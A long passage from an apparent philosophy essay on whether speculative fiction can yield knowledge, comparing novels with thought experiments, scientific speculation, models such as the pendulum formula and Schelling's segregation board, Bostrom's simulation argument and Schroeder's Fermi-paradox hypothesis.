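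De Smedt and De Cruz think that the detail in speculative fiction gives it an advantage over the bare scenarios that philosophers usually invent. In one standard scenario, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Readers usually approve of diverting it, but feel little about the choice. In "33", an episode of the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, the last humans are fleeing through space from enemies who catch up with them every 33 minutes. Their leaders suspect that the enemy is tracking a ship carrying 1,345 people, and reluctantly decide to destroy it. The pursuit stops, but the president keeps the ship's name on a piece of paper on her desk.

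The episode can give viewers some idea of how it might feel to make such a decision, but they can't check its accuracy. It can't show that the decision was right, because the writers decided that the pursuit would stop. Still, bare scenarios also distort judgment. De Smedt and De Cruz cite an experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in which professional philosophers judged versions of the trolley case differently depending on reading order.

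Stories may also make people more willing to consider unfamiliar positions. In an experiment by Djikic and colleagues (2013), people who had just read fiction expressed less dislike of uncertainty than people who had read a non-fiction piece of similar length and difficulty. De Smedt and De Cruz suggest that this is partly because a novel doesn't require the reader to reach a decision. Being more comfortable with uncertainty could help people think of new possibilities, but they also need to be able to reject bad ones.

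The detail in a novel can reveal consequences that a short scenario would miss. Joe Haldeman's *The Forever War* (1974) starts from a real effect of relativity, that less time passes for fast travellers than for people at home. His soldiers are away for months while centuries pass on Earth. Each time they return, food prices, medicine, sexual customs and even the language are stranger to them. Haldeman invented the particular changes, but any army fighting at such distances and speeds would face the general problem of returning to an unfamiliar society, which a physics textbook might not mention.

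A novelist can also use detail to remove difficulties. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), the people of the Moon live almost without laws. Libertarians on Earth have to say what should happen when today's wealth derives from past injustice, but Heinlein's colonists descend from convicts who arrived with nothing, so the question hardly arises. Libertarians also have to say who would protect people's rights without a government. On the Moon, a murdered man's friends kill the murderer, and this works because everybody knows who deserved to die. De Smedt and De Cruz say the novel shows in detail how an anarchist society could function, but it shows this only for a society with those convenient features.

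### Writing as reasoning

An author may learn more from a story than its readers do. In *Fiction Writing as Philosophical Methodology*, Uckelman (2024) argues that constructing a plot is a form of reasoning. A writer begins with a "what if" question, such as what would happen if someone who had stored much of their memory online moved to a place without internet access. The writer then has to work out what the characters would do, given what they want and know. The characters' motives are like premises, their actions are like conclusions, and the hero's opponents are like objections. A character who appears from nowhere to rescue the hero is like a premise added at the last minute to save an argument.

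Uckelman doesn't think stories are just thought experiments. Many thought experiments are meant to show that a theory has a false consequence, but a novelist usually wants to know how the theory would affect particular people. For example, a novelist who builds a society on a principle of justice has to decide what happens there on an ordinary day, whereas a philosopher can defend the principle in general terms.

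She considers the objection that nobody should trust conclusions drawn from premises the writer knows are false. One of her replies is that people can still learn what would follow if the premises were true, since human nature remains the same in an invented world. Another is that stories can be like the diagrams mathematicians draw to help them find a proof, which they may leave out of the published paper.

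The comparison with diagrams seems right, but it also shows why the story is not enough. Other mathematicians can check the proof without the diagram, while a novelist can judge whether a character would really act in a certain way only by their own sense of what is believable. That sense works best for people and situations like those they know, but when Schroeder worked out how a species might lose its consciousness, he was reasoning about creatures whose nature he had invented.

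### Currie's objection

In *Imagining and Knowing* (2020), Gregory Currie argues that people often exaggerate how much fiction can teach. He doesn't deny that readers sometimes gain reasonable beliefs, or even knowledge. But in *Book Symposium*, a short summary of his case, he says that the comparison between fiction and good thought experiments "breaks down under pressure".

Good thought experiments are simple. Galileo didn't say who owned the cannon ball, because it doesn't matter. According to Lamarque's review of *Imagining and Knowing*, Currie thinks that literature's complicated narratives and the importance of its style count against comparing it to thought experiments. Currie and colleagues explain that a novel may have dozens of characters and surprising turns, and its author wants readers to love some people and hate others. When readers come to agree with a view, they may be responding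 to the argument or just to the charm of the character who holds it. Psychologists have found such a "halo effect" in ordinary life, where people tend to rate someone they find attractive as more intelligent.

Currie doubts that great novelists have special insight into human affairs, since nobody has tested whether they do. Currie and colleagues discuss Henry James's *The Golden Bowl*, in which a father and daughter slowly reach an understanding. Many critics admire James's psychological insight, but we seem to have no way to check whether real people would behave as the father and daughter do.

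Lamarque quotes another of Currie's worries, that novels give readers an "easily won certainty" about what people are thinking. A novelist can just tell readers that a character is jealous, but in real life we have to guess from what people say and do, so reading many novels might make us overconfident. Currie also considers whether readers partly pretend to learn. Just as they pretend that the characters are real, they may pretend that the story is teaching them something about life.

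### Replies to Currie

Kind points out that philosophers' thought experiments contain distracting details too. In a famous example by Judith Jarvis Thomson, music lovers kidnap you and connect your body to an unconscious violinist, who will die unless you stay connected for nine months. Thomson used it to argue that a right to life does not include a right to use someone else's body. Readers with bad memories of violin lessons might react differently from readers who are married to violinists, but philosophers think readers can usually set such feelings aside. Kind sees no reason why readers of novels couldn't do the same.

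Kind also thinks that some seemingly irrelevant details matter. In Andy Weir's *Project Hail Mary* (2021), the hero meets Rocky, an alien engineer from a species that has no eyes and finds its way by sound and vibration. Kind thinks of the book as an extended thought experiment about how such a species would live, do science and reach space. She says that a brief description would have taught her much less.

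In the novel, Rocky's people live beneath an atmosphere so thick that it protects them from radiation in space. They have never discovered this radiation, and it kills Rocky's crewmates on the voyage. Readers can follow why a species in that position might miss something that human scientists found, and they can check the physics elsewhere. They learn that if intelligent beings live under such an atmosphere, those beings may not know about space radiation when they first leave home, but the novel gives no reason to think that such beings exist.

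The philosopher Ian Stoner replied to Kind that short thought experiments are like surgical tools, which target one belief, whereas science fiction is more like travel, which gives people a new perspective on their values. He thinks Currie is basically right about short thought experiments, because if Thomson had padded out her example into a short story, readers would have found it harder to form such a specific belief from it.

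Stoner (2020), in *Stable Strategies for Personal Development*, uses a story more directly. In Eileen Gunn's "Stable Strategies for Middle Management", an office worker named Margaret buys genetic changes to help her become a boss. They give her the body and instincts of an insect, and she bites off her manager's head. Stoner thinks she has made a mistake even though the product works perfectly, because she wanted the wrong thing and the changes make it harder for her to grow out of wanting it. He argues by analogy that we would probably make the same mistake if we could change ourselves so radically.

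An argument by analogy is only as good as the similarity between the cases. An obvious objection is that Margaret's values are immature, whereas ours are settled. Stoner answers with research by Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), who found that people of all ages believe they have changed a lot but will change little in future. This research, rather than Margaret's invented life, gives us reason to expect our values to change, and the story makes it easier to see why that matters.

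Brian Boyd, in a review essay on Currie's book, answers the complaint that nobody tests what novelists say. He argues that audiences test stories against their own highly developed intuitions, critics test them too, and storytellers correct one another. James Joyce challenged Homer, for example, and David Sloan Wilson's *Atlas Hugged* is a reply to Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*. Boyd adds that scientists don't rely only on safe methods either, since they aim at bold discoveries that may overturn what seemed secure.

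Audiences are probably good at noticing when a character behaves unlike anyone they have met. But readers also reward stories for being exciting or moving, and Currie thinks an audience is "simply not tuned to the issue of truthfulness". Competition between novelists is a weaker test than competition between scientists, because each novelist can make the events of their own story prove them right.

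Alex Fisher's *In defence of fictional examples* argues that invented examples can sometimes show that something really happens. Fisher discusses Miranda Fricker's idea of testimonial injustice, which occurs when prejudice leads people to give someone's word less credit than it deserves. One of Fricker's examples comes from Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which an Alabama jury refuses to believe a Black man who is telling the truth. Lee made up the trial, but Fisher thinks the example still shows that this injustice exists, because the story reflects racial relations that really existed.

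Fisher adds the condition that readers must have reason to believe the example is accurate in the relevant way. If they do, much of the support comes from what they know about American history. Someone who knew nothing about it could learn from the trial what testimonial injustice is, but not whether it was common. *An error concerning noses* describes how Eden Warwick ignored this condition in *Nasology* (1848). Warwick argued that the shape of a person's nose reveals their character, and cited as evidence Fagin's hawk-like nose and Oliver's fine Greek nose in Dickens's *Oliver Twist*. Dickens was a good observer of people, but he was free to choose his characters' noses, so the novel is not evidence that the link exists in real people.

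Fisher also sees an advantage in the access that novels give to characters' minds. Critics of Fricker have disputed what Carmita Wood, one of her real examples, understood about the sexual harassment she suffered. Nobody can have the same dispute about a character whose thoughts the author has described in detail. The same access worries Currie, and both philosophers may be right. Certainty about a character's thoughts is useful for explaining an idea, since everyone can agree on the example, but it misleads anyone who hopes to learn how easily they can read the thoughts of real people.

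Fisher's last point is that thought experiments can mislead by being too simple. In the Ticking Bomb case, the only way to stop a terrorist attack is to torture a suspect, who will then reveal the truth. Many people conclude that torture is sometimes permissible. But the case assumes that torture works, whereas real victims often say false things to make it stop. Fisher thinks novels are often better placed to include such facts. This is a good answer to Currie's preference for simplicity, although a detailed story can also leave out inconvenient facts, as Heinlein's Moon shows.

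### Whether the knowledge depends on the fiction

Most literary cognitivists have tried to show only that people learn from novels. Plumer thinks this is too easy, because novels contain plenty of real science and history, and nobody denies that readers can learn some of it. He therefore adopts a stricter definition from the philosopher Mitchell Green, on which the knowledge must depend crucially on the work's being fiction. Readers may be able to get the same knowledge in other ways, but the fact that the author made things up must help explain how they get it from the work.

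Many supposed benefits of literature do not depend on its being fiction. Martha Nussbaum argues that Dickens's *Hard Times* helps readers recognise factory workers as people with ambitions and a rich inner life. But Dickens had worked in a factory as a boy, and a good memoir could have the same effect. If the novel turned out to be more autobiographical than people think, readers would learn no less from it.

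Plumer finds more promise in stories that suppose something false and follow the consequences. Green reads Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* in this way, as an argument against hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that we should aim at the greatest total of pleasure. Green supposes that a society follows this theory and infers that its people would lack freedom of thought and the ability to reflect critically on their surroundings. Life there would be intolerable to anyone who still had those abilities, so the society would be unacceptable. Green concludes that the theory is wrong about how to achieve happiness.

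Plumer objects that we don't know the supposition is false. For all anyone knows, some society has been organised like that, or will be. If so, Huxley was describing a real possibility, and it is unclear why it should matter that he made it up. The supposition becomes clearly fictional if we include the state-issued drug soma, the compulsory orgies and the hatcheries that produce human embryos. But the more the argument depends on such details, the less it can show about any real society. Green left them out and stated the argument in general terms.

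This seems to be a problem for a certain claim about literature, but less of one for readers who just want to know whether the conclusion is true. The argument's other weaknesses matter more to them. Huxley decided that a society devoted to pleasure would suppress thought, but someone could write an equally readable novel in which free discussion is one of such a society's greatest pleasures. A hedonist could also point out that most of Huxley's citizens are happy. The story is good at making readers notice that they value freedom and truth as well as pleasure, which is the sort of unnoticed evidence Lewis had in mind.

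Plumer thinks alternative history may offer a better case. Robert Harris's *Fatherland* (1992) is set in 1964, after Germany has won the war in Europe, so its premise is clearly false. A cause is roughly something without which the outcome would have been different, so a knowledgeable author who works out what might have happened can help readers understand what did happen. Historians also use this method, and Plumer adds that they have better evidence and stricter standards.

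He doubts that Galileo's example helps literary cognitivists at all. Someone could tie two real balls together and drop them, so what we learn about the balls doesn't depend on their being imaginary. The qualities that make a thought experiment good, such as precision and directness, also tend to make a story bad.

### *Fail Safe* and its premises

In the film *Fail Safe* (1964), an electronic fault sends a nuclear attack order to a group of American bombers, and nobody can call them back as they fly towards Moscow. Currie and colleagues use the film to answer the objection that only real events can tell us anything. People who want to know how a plan might fail can't always wait for it to fail, so they have to imagine a failure that is compatible with the plan, and then change the plan.

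On Norton's view of thought experiments, the film can be read as an argument with two premises. The first is that the real controls on American bombers worked as the film describes, and the second is that controls of that kind could fail in the way it describes. If both are true, an accidental attack could really have happened. Viewers can judge the second premise by following the plot, but they can't tell from the film whether the first is true. The film ends with a notice of the official position of the Defense Department and the Air Force that their safeguards made such events impossible.

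Suppose a viewer thought there was a 1 per cent chance of an accidental attack within ten years, but would raise this to 10 per cent if the controls were as the film describes. If the viewer thinks the film is as likely to be right about the controls as wrong, the new estimate should be halfway between the two, or 5.5 per cent. If the viewer then learns that the film is wrong about them, the estimate should go back to 1 per cent, however convincing the plot was. According to Currie and colleagues, it is widely accepted that the film misdescribed the real procedures.

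They mention a possible defence, that the film is still valuable because it shows how terrible a failure would be and because it is plausible that some failure could happen. They suggest that Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove*, released the same year, may make this point better because it is too absurd for anyone to check its details. But evidence that the real system could fail has to come from real events, such as the morning in November 1979 when a training program made American warning computers show a large Soviet missile attack.

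## How speculation in science differs from invention in a story

Scientists, like novelists, go beyond the evidence. They often propose ideas that nothing yet supports, and they calculate with weightless strings and frictionless slopes that they know don't exist. Since scientists learn a great deal this way, it may seem that novelists could too.

### Speculating and making things up

In *Speculation: Within and About Science* (2019), the philosopher Peter Achinstein says that people speculate when they introduce an assumption to explain, predict or calculate something without knowing that there is evidence for it. They usually think the assumption is true, or at least that it might be.

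Achinstein holds that a fact can raise the probability of a hypothesis without being evidence for it. Buying one of a million lottery tickets raises the probability that you will win, but it gives little reason to believe you will. He therefore requires evidence to make it more probable than not that there is an explanatory link between the hypothesis and the facts, for instance that the hypothesis explains them.

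Schindler, in *Speculation*, a review of the book, thinks Achinstein's definition covers too much. Achinstein is willing to call Newton's law of gravitation a speculation, which Schindler finds clearly wrong. The definition also depends on what a particular person knows, so someone who has never come across the evidence for man-made climate change would be speculating about it, though we would normally call that person ignorant. Asking what evidence scientists as a group have would easily fix this second problem.

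Achinstein also counts as speculation some assumptions that nobody believes. In 1855 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell studied electric and magnetic fields by imagining a fluid that cannot be compressed, because physicists already had the mathematics of flowing liquids. He warned readers that it was "not even a hypothetical fluid". In *Speculation*, another review of the book, Haufe (2019) replies that Maxwell was no more speculating than Shakespeare was when he made Hamlet a nobleman. Asking for evidence of Hamlet's noble birth would misunderstand what a play is.

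Haufe's comparison seems right, and it means that the same sentence can be an invention in a story and a speculation outside it. When Schroeder wrote in *Permanence* that conscious species lose their consciousness, he was deciding what happens in the novel's galaxy, so he needed no evidence. A reader who suggests that the same thing happens in our galaxy is speculating, and may be wrong.

### When speculation is legitimate

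Achinstein rejects three simple views of when scientists may speculate. Newton held that they should not speculate at all, but he did so himself. William Whewell and Karl Popper allowed speculation if scientists later test it, which leaves open how soon they must do so. Paul Feyerabend, as Achinstein reads him, wanted no restrictions. Achinstein thinks the answer depends on the speculator's aims and knowledge. Schindler complains that Achinstein never makes the standards clear.

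In *Science & Speculation* (2021), Adrian Currie thinks we should judge a speculation by the job it is meant to do. (He is not Gregory Currie, who doubts that fiction teaches as much as people say.) Some speculations open up a new area of research or help scientists design an experiment. Others link separate bodies of knowledge, or show that a theory could be true of something. A hypothesis that does only the last job needs no evidence, but one that links bodies of knowledge does. In earlier work with Kim Sterelny, he called speculation idle when it does nothing to direct further inquiry.

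On this view, it is fair to complain when someone presents a speculation as a finding. Adrian Currie cites the philosopher Derek Turner's criticism of a Smithsonian display in which a *Tyrannosaurus* fights a *Triceratops*. Turner says there is no evidence that such fights took place and suspects that the display reflects our taste for duels.

Larry Laudan (1977) drew a related distinction between accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, and pursuing it, which means working on it. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, gives the example of Barry Marshall and Robert Warren's theory that bacteria cause peptic ulcers. Most research at the time favoured the rival theory that acid causes them, so scientists had good reason not to accept the new one yet. But it was well worth investigating, and it turned out to be right about most ulcers. New theories could not gain support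 if scientists worked only on theories that already had strong support.

Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, compare choosing what to pursue to making an investment, in which scientists weigh what they might learn, and how likely they are to learn it, against the cost. Suppose two projects cost the same. One has a 60 per cent chance of yielding 1 unit of knowledge, and the other has a 5 per cent chance of yielding 30. The expected gains are 0.6 and 1.5, so the second project is the better choice even though it will probably fail. Duerr and Fischer think that scientists usually can't put numbers on these things, but that competent judges can still weigh them.

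Physicists had an unusually good case for looking for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider because they expected to learn something important whether they found the particle or ruled it out.

A promising scientific idea also has to suggest further research. Ernest Rutherford compared the hydrogen atom to the Solar System, with a heavy nucleus in place of the Sun. Because astronomers understood the Solar System well, physicists could use the comparison to decide which quantities in the atom to work out next. A novelist can make an idea exciting without suggesting any research.

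### How something could have happened

In 1952 a magazine printed a puzzle about a baseball game on the radio. The announcer said that a long fly ball was going to hit high on the fence, and then that the centre fielder had caught it. Listeners who knew that the fence was twenty feet high couldn't see how he had reached it. He had run up the ladder of a high scorekeeper's platform at the back of the field.

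William Dray used this example in *Explaining Why and Explaining How*, a chapter of a 1957 book, to introduce what he called how-possibly explanations. Mentioning the platform removes the listeners' reason for thinking that the fielder couldn't have caught the ball, but it doesn't show that he was bound to catch it. Dray thought that removing that reason could be a complete explanation.

In Dray's example the platform was really there, but philosophers of biology often use his term "how-possibly explanation" for accounts in which the equivalent of the platform is a guess. According to Pearson's *How-Possibly Explanation in Biology* (2018), Robert Brandon regards such accounts as incomplete because they lack some of the evidence that would show what actually happened. Patrick Forber agrees about accounts of particular populations, but thinks an abstract model can be complete because it aims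 only to show that an outcome is consistent with certain assumptions.

In 1994, Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger published a model of this abstract sort, which helps to answer the old complaint that the eye is too complicated to have evolved. They described a route from a flat patch of light-sensitive cells to an eye with a lens in 1,829 steps, each of which changes some feature by 1 per cent and improves vision. On cautious assumptions about heredity and natural selection, the whole route takes fewer than 400,000 generations. Even if no animal ever followed that exact route, the model is a good answer to the claim that there wasn't enough time.

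A novelist could describe eyes evolving, and the novel might be consistent. But Nilsson and Pelger had to use the actual laws of optics and realistic rates of change to estimate how long an eye would take to evolve, so their result bears on what is biologically possible. If their assumptions about heredity were too generous, a critic could change them and recalculate the time.

### The charge of telling just-so stories

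Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories* (1902) explain how the camel got his hump and the leopard his spots. Critics use the name for evolutionary explanations that sound plausible but have little else in their favour. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) is the best-known attack on such explanations.

The title of Gould and Lewontin's paper refers to the tapering triangular spaces under the dome of St Mark's in Venice. Anyone who puts a dome on rounded arches gets such spaces, and the artists made use of them, though the mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the architect designed the spaces to hold the pictures. Gould and Lewontin thought that many features of animals might likewise be by-products, and that biologists too often assumed that natural selection had shaped each one for a purpose. They argued that when one such explanation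 failed, biologists would replace it with another of the same kind, and would accept an account merely because it was consistent with natural selection, although "plausible stories can always be told".

One of their examples is David Barash's 1976 study of mountain bluebirds. Barash put a stuffed male near each of two nests while the resident male was away looking for food. He did this once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. Before the eggs were laid, the returning males attacked the model and were aggressive towards their mates. They did much less of both afterwards. Barash concluded that males are most hostile to intruders while a rival could still father the chicks.

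Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might just have learned that the model was a fake. Barash's results were about equally likely under either explanation, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. Gould and Lewontin suggested testing between the two by showing the model to some males for the first time after the eggs were laid. Suppose such a male would ignore it with probability 0.8 if Barash was right and 0.2 if males have to learn that it is a fake. Seeing him ignore it would then multiply the odds in favour of Barash's explanation by 4.

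Morton and colleagues (1978) repeated the work with eastern bluebirds and never saw a male attack his mate after inspecting the model. They kept Barash's explanation and suggested that replacement females are scarce among eastern bluebirds, so males can't be choosy. They may be right, but Gould and Lewontin asked what use a theory is if no careful study can count against it.

The biologist Ernst Mayr replied to Gould and Lewontin in 1983 that trying a second explanation after the first fails is ordinary scientific practice, and that biologists can hardly show that a feature arose by chance without first ruling out selection. He was right about the practice, but it doesn't justify accepting the second explanation before anyone has tested it. Queller (1995) challenged Gould and Lewontin more playfully, by imitating their wordplay and caricature.

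Adrian Currie and Sterelny defend storytelling about the past by arguing that it is harder than it looks. Suppose a group of animals disappears from a region's fossil record at about the time grassland replaced forest there. A palaeontologist might guess that the animals died out because they could not adapt. That guess has to fit what others have found about the animals' teeth, the dates of the rocks and the effects of spreading grass on other species. If the animals turn out to have eaten leaves, the guess becomes more plausible, and if they ate grass, it becomes less plausible. A novelist using the same explanation could give the animals whatever teeth it required.

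### From possible to supported

Brandon lists five kinds of evidence that a complete explanation needs, and his list is a useful guide to how scientists can get beyond a plausible story. The peppered moth illustrates them. British peppered moths were once nearly all pale. Collectors recorded a dark one in Manchester in 1848, and by 1895 about 98 per cent of the moths there were dark. In 1896 the entomologist J. W. Tutt suggested that soot had blackened the trees, so birds could see pale moths more easily and ate more of them. At that stage his suggestion was a how-possibly explanation.

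Brandon asks first for evidence that selection took place. The dark form spread too fast for chance to be a likely cause, and it declined again after the air became cleaner. Second, he asks for an ecological reason for the selection. Michael Majerus released nearly 5,000 moths near Cambridge between 2001 and 2007, when the trees there were clean, and found that birds ate a larger share of the dark ones. Third, he asks for evidence that the feature is heritable. Breeders had shown this long before geneticists identified the DNA responsible in 2016. Fourth, he asks how populations mix. Moths that fly between districts help explain why some dark ones lived where the air was clean. Finally, biologists need to know which form came first, and old collections show it was the pale one.

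Other sciences need similar evidence. In the 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling used coins on a board to show that a neighbourhood can become sharply segregated even if everyone would be content to live in a mixed one. Each coin moves only when too few of its neighbours are like it, but its move can leave other coins with too few similar neighbours, so they move too. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), the philosopher Emily Sullivan uses this model to show how segregation could arise. To explain segregation in a real city, researchers also need evidence that people there move for such reasons. According to *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026), an account is worth taking seriously even as a possibility only if it fits into existing theory, agrees with evidence from systems that scientists already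 understand, or can be tested empirically.

### Models as fictions

Everyone understands that Schelling's board only represents a city, and some philosophers have concluded that scientific models are a kind of fiction. Peter Godfrey-Smith suggested in 2006 that scientists often treat a model as an imaginary thing that would be concrete if it were real, much as readers treat a town in a novel. Roman Frigg (2010) developed the comparison using Kendall Walton's theory that a novel is a prop in a game of make-believe. Suppose a physicist describes a planet and a star as perfect spheres that attract only each other. It is then true in the model that the planet's orbit is an ellipse, although the description doesn't mention ellipses. In the same way, it is true in the Holmes stories that Paddington is the shorter walk from Baker Street.

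Michael Weisberg objected that two scientists may picture the same model differently, and that some mathematical models are too complicated for anyone to picture. Arnon Levy and Adam Toon kept the idea of make-believe but dropped the imaginary objects. On their view, a physicist who ignores air resistance is imagining something false about a real pendulum. Tarja Knuuttila, an editor of *Modeling the Possible* (2025), prefers to think of models as artefacts that people build to answer particular questions.

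Ronald Giere's objection matters most for learning from fiction. He accepted that models and novels are both products of the imagination, but thought people use them for different purposes. Physicists use a model to make claims about a real system, and they want to know how wrong those claims could be.

### The pendulum

The usual formula for the period of a pendulum, the time it takes to swing there and back, is

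$$T_0 = 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{L}{g}}$$

where L is the length from the pivot to the centre of the bob and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 metres per second squared. For a pendulum one metre long, this gives 2.006 seconds.

The formula falsely treats gravity's pull on the bob towards its lowest point as proportional to the bob's angle from the vertical, when it is proportional to the sine of that angle. If the pendulum swings out to 20 degrees on each side, its largest angle is 0.3491 in radians, the units that the calculation uses, and the sine is 0.3420. The formula then overstates the pull by about 2 per cent at the ends of the swing and by less everywhere else. Since the period depends on the square root of the pull, the formula's value for the period is wrong by at most about 1 per cent.

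A more exact calculation narrows this down. If θ is the largest angle in radians, the true period is

$$T = T_0\left(1 + \frac{\theta^2}{16} + \frac{11\,\theta^4}{3072} + \dots\right)$$

For a pendulum released at 20 degrees, the first correction to the simple formula is 0.0076 and the second is only 0.00005. Anyone can therefore calculate, before releasing a one-metre pendulum, that its period will be 2.021 seconds, about 0.8 per cent longer than the simple formula gives. The formula's error is 0.05 per cent at 5 degrees and 18 per cent at 90 degrees.

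Physicists can estimate the effect of the other simplifications in the same way. For example, the formula treats the bob as a single point. If the bob is a ball with a radius of 3 centimetres, the period of the one-metre pendulum is about 0.02 per cent longer. A student who times a 20-degree swing and uses the simple formula to calculate g will get about 9.66 instead of 9.81, but can use the theory to correct the error.

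The formula gives knowledge although it is false, because physicists know what each symbol stands for and how large the error can be. Frigg and James Nguyen call the rule that translates features of a model into claims about a real thing a "key". The scale of a map is such a rule, since it translates centimetres into kilometres.

Some parts of some stories can be checked against knowledge from outside the story. Hal Clement gave the planet Mesklin a definite size, mass and speed of rotation, so readers can use ordinary physics to calculate its gravity. When people did so more carefully, they found that the gravity at the poles was well below the 700 times Earth's that he had given. But they used physics to find the mistake, and they could have done the same calculation for a planet in a textbook exercise.

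Most of what interests readers in a novel comes with no estimate of its accuracy. Nobody can say that Heinlein's account of life on a Moon without laws is accurate to within 10 per cent, or how quickly it would become less accurate if the colony grew. Many scientific models also lack such estimates. Schelling's model of segregation, which uses coins on a board, doesn't come with an estimate of how far a real city will differ from the board, so researchers also need evidence from the city.

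### One idea as a novel and as an argument

In Daniel Galouye's novel *Simulacron-3* (1964), a team of computer scientists builds a simulated world as a substitute for market research. The simulated people are conscious and don't know they are simulated. When one of the scientists, Morton Lynch, vanishes, his colleague Douglas Hall finds that nobody else remembers him. Hall learns that his own world is a simulation too, and that he remembers Lynch only because of a computer glitch.

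The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned a similar idea into an argument in 2003. Suppose that some civilisations become able to run many detailed simulations of their ancestors, with conscious people in them. Let f be the fraction of civilisations like ours that get that far, and N the average number of simulations that each of them runs. Suppose too that an average of H people live in a civilisation before it reaches that stage, and that each simulation contains the same number. For every H people who are not simulated, there are then f × N × H who are. The simulated fraction of all these people is

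$$\frac{fNH}{fNH + H} = \frac{fN}{fN + 1}$$

If only one civilisation in a thousand gets that far, f is 0.001. If each of those runs a million simulations, f × N is 1,000 and the fraction is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 per cent.

Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things is true: nearly all civilisations like ours fail to reach the stage where they could simulate people like us, nearly all those that reach it choose to run hardly any such simulations, or nearly everyone with experiences like ours is simulated. He thought it sensible to divide one's confidence roughly evenly between the three, so he did not conclude that we are in a simulation.

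De Smedt and De Cruz say that Bostrom echoes Galouye's conclusion that if you can simulate minds, you are very likely to be in a simulation yourself. That seems to give the novel too much credit, since Hall discovers that his own world is a simulation but doesn't work out how common simulations are. Their claim that novelists explore the ethical side more fully is better supported. Hall's creator turns out to be a malicious sadist, and readers have to ask whether such a being could count as a god. Bostrom mentions only briefly that the people running a simulation would be like gods to those inside it.

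Because Bostrom stated his assumptions, his critics can say which one they reject and calculate what follows. If someone thinks only one civilisation in a billion gets that far but keeps N at a million, f × N is 0.001 and the simulated fraction falls to about 0.1 per cent. Someone else might accept Bostrom's figures but think that simulations would be small, because simulating one town would take less computing power than simulating a whole history. If each simulation contains a thousandth as many people as a real civilisation, the simulated fraction falls from 99.9 per cent to 50 per cent.

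Other critics reject some of Bostrom's non-numerical assumptions. One is that a computer running the right program would be conscious. If that is false, we can't be simulated, because we are conscious. Another is that if 99.9 per cent of people with experiences like ours are simulated, each of us should be 99.9 per cent confident that we are simulated. The philosopher Brian Weatherson disputed this second assumption in 2003.

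Bostrom's estimates of what future computers could do depend on what we have learned about physics. Jonathan Birch (2013) argued that if we are in a simulation, we have only studied simulated physics, and computers in the world outside may have quite different limits. This makes it hard to use what we know about computers as evidence that we are simulated. Hall avoids this problem in *Simulacron-3* because Galouye decided what the world outside is like and arranged for Hall to find out.

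## Ideas from novels that scientists examined

A few scientists have taken an idea from a novel and examined it as they would examine a colleague's. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach separated the context of discovery, in which somebody thinks of a hypothesis, from the context of justification, in which people assess the reasons for believing it. On this distinction, it doesn't matter to the assessment that a novelist thought of the hypothesis. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene when he dozed by the fire and dreamed of a snake seizing its own tail. The dream was no evidence for the ring, but chemists had better reasons to believe in it, such as the fact that replacing any one of benzene's six hydrogen atoms with chlorine gives the same compound, as it should if the six are evenly spaced round a ring. Karl Popper had taken a similar view in 1934.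 He left the question of how people think of theories to psychologists, and thought that the logic of science deals only with testing them.

Critics object that scientists can't test every idea, and that they already consider plausibility when they choose which to study. N. R. Hanson argued in 1958 that there are reasons for suggesting a hypothesis as well as reasons for accepting it. Wesley Salmon used Bayes' rule to argue that estimating the prior probability of a hypothesis is part of justifying it, because a favourable test means little if the hypothesis was absurd to begin with.

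A novelist's idea therefore deserves the same consideration as anyone else's, but scientists need a reason from outside the novel to spend time on it. According to *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), many answers to Fermi's paradox lack such independent support. People consider the idea that all other civilisations hide, or destroy themselves, because it would explain the silence rather than because it is plausible in itself. Karl Schroeder's answer in *Permanence* had some independent support, since it starts from what biologists know about natural selection.

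### The fate of Schroeder's hypothesis

In Schroeder's *Permanence*, species that have mastered their surroundings come to rely on instinct. One character says that our ancestors had to think about throwing stones, while we throw without thinking. Given enough time, the character says, physics and engineering could also become instinctive, until a species maintained its machines without needing to think.

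The character also compares civilisation to people who move into a swamp and drain it. Over thousands or millions of years, some war or breakdown will interrupt the work, and the crocodiles will take over again, because they only have to swim and eat. The builders of Dis had studied earlier starfaring species and knew the danger, but fitter descendants with no use for tools or history still replaced them on all their worlds.

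The astronomer Milan Ćirković heard about the novel in 2003 from a fellow researcher, Anders Sandberg. In a 2005 paper, Ćirković called the theory behind it adaptationism, the view that natural selection explains most traits of living things well enough for biologists to ignore other causes. Selection preserves a trait only while it is useful. According to this theory, a species lives for a long time by direct adaptation, meaning that its body and instincts suit its surroundings. It then switches quickly to technology, which is less stable, and slowly returns to direct adaptation.

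Ćirković also worked out that, on Schroeder's account, fast evolution only brings the decline of civilisations sooner, whereas people usually assume that it produces very advanced ones. He linked the idea to a 1987 suggestion by the palaeontologist David Raup that animals on other planets might evolve the ability to communicate by radio without being intelligent. If so, their signals could outlast those of any civilisation, and astronomers could look for them.

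Ćirković said he was not promoting the hypothesis, and pointed out a weakness in it. A civilisation that foresaw its decline could set up a series of safeguards, each of which takes over when the previous one fails. If ten independent safeguards each had a 10 per cent chance of failing in a given period, the chance of all ten failing would be one in ten billion. Schroeder could reply that the safeguards wouldn't be independent, because a species that stops thinking would neglect all of them at once.

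Later that year he returned to the subject with two biologists in *Adaptationism Fails to Resolve Fermi's Paradox* (Ćirković, Dragićević and Berić-Bjedov, 2005). They repeated the point about safeguards as part of a broader objection that a technological species may stop evolving by natural selection. It can choose its own future, and intelligent machines may replace it.

They also objected that Schroeder's idea requires knowledge to be finite, since a species can't finish mastering a subject that has no end. Mathematics seems inexhaustible, and there may be infinitely many universes to study. This objection seems weak because a species can survive without knowing all of mathematics, and they acknowledged in a footnote that the amount of useful knowledge might be finite.

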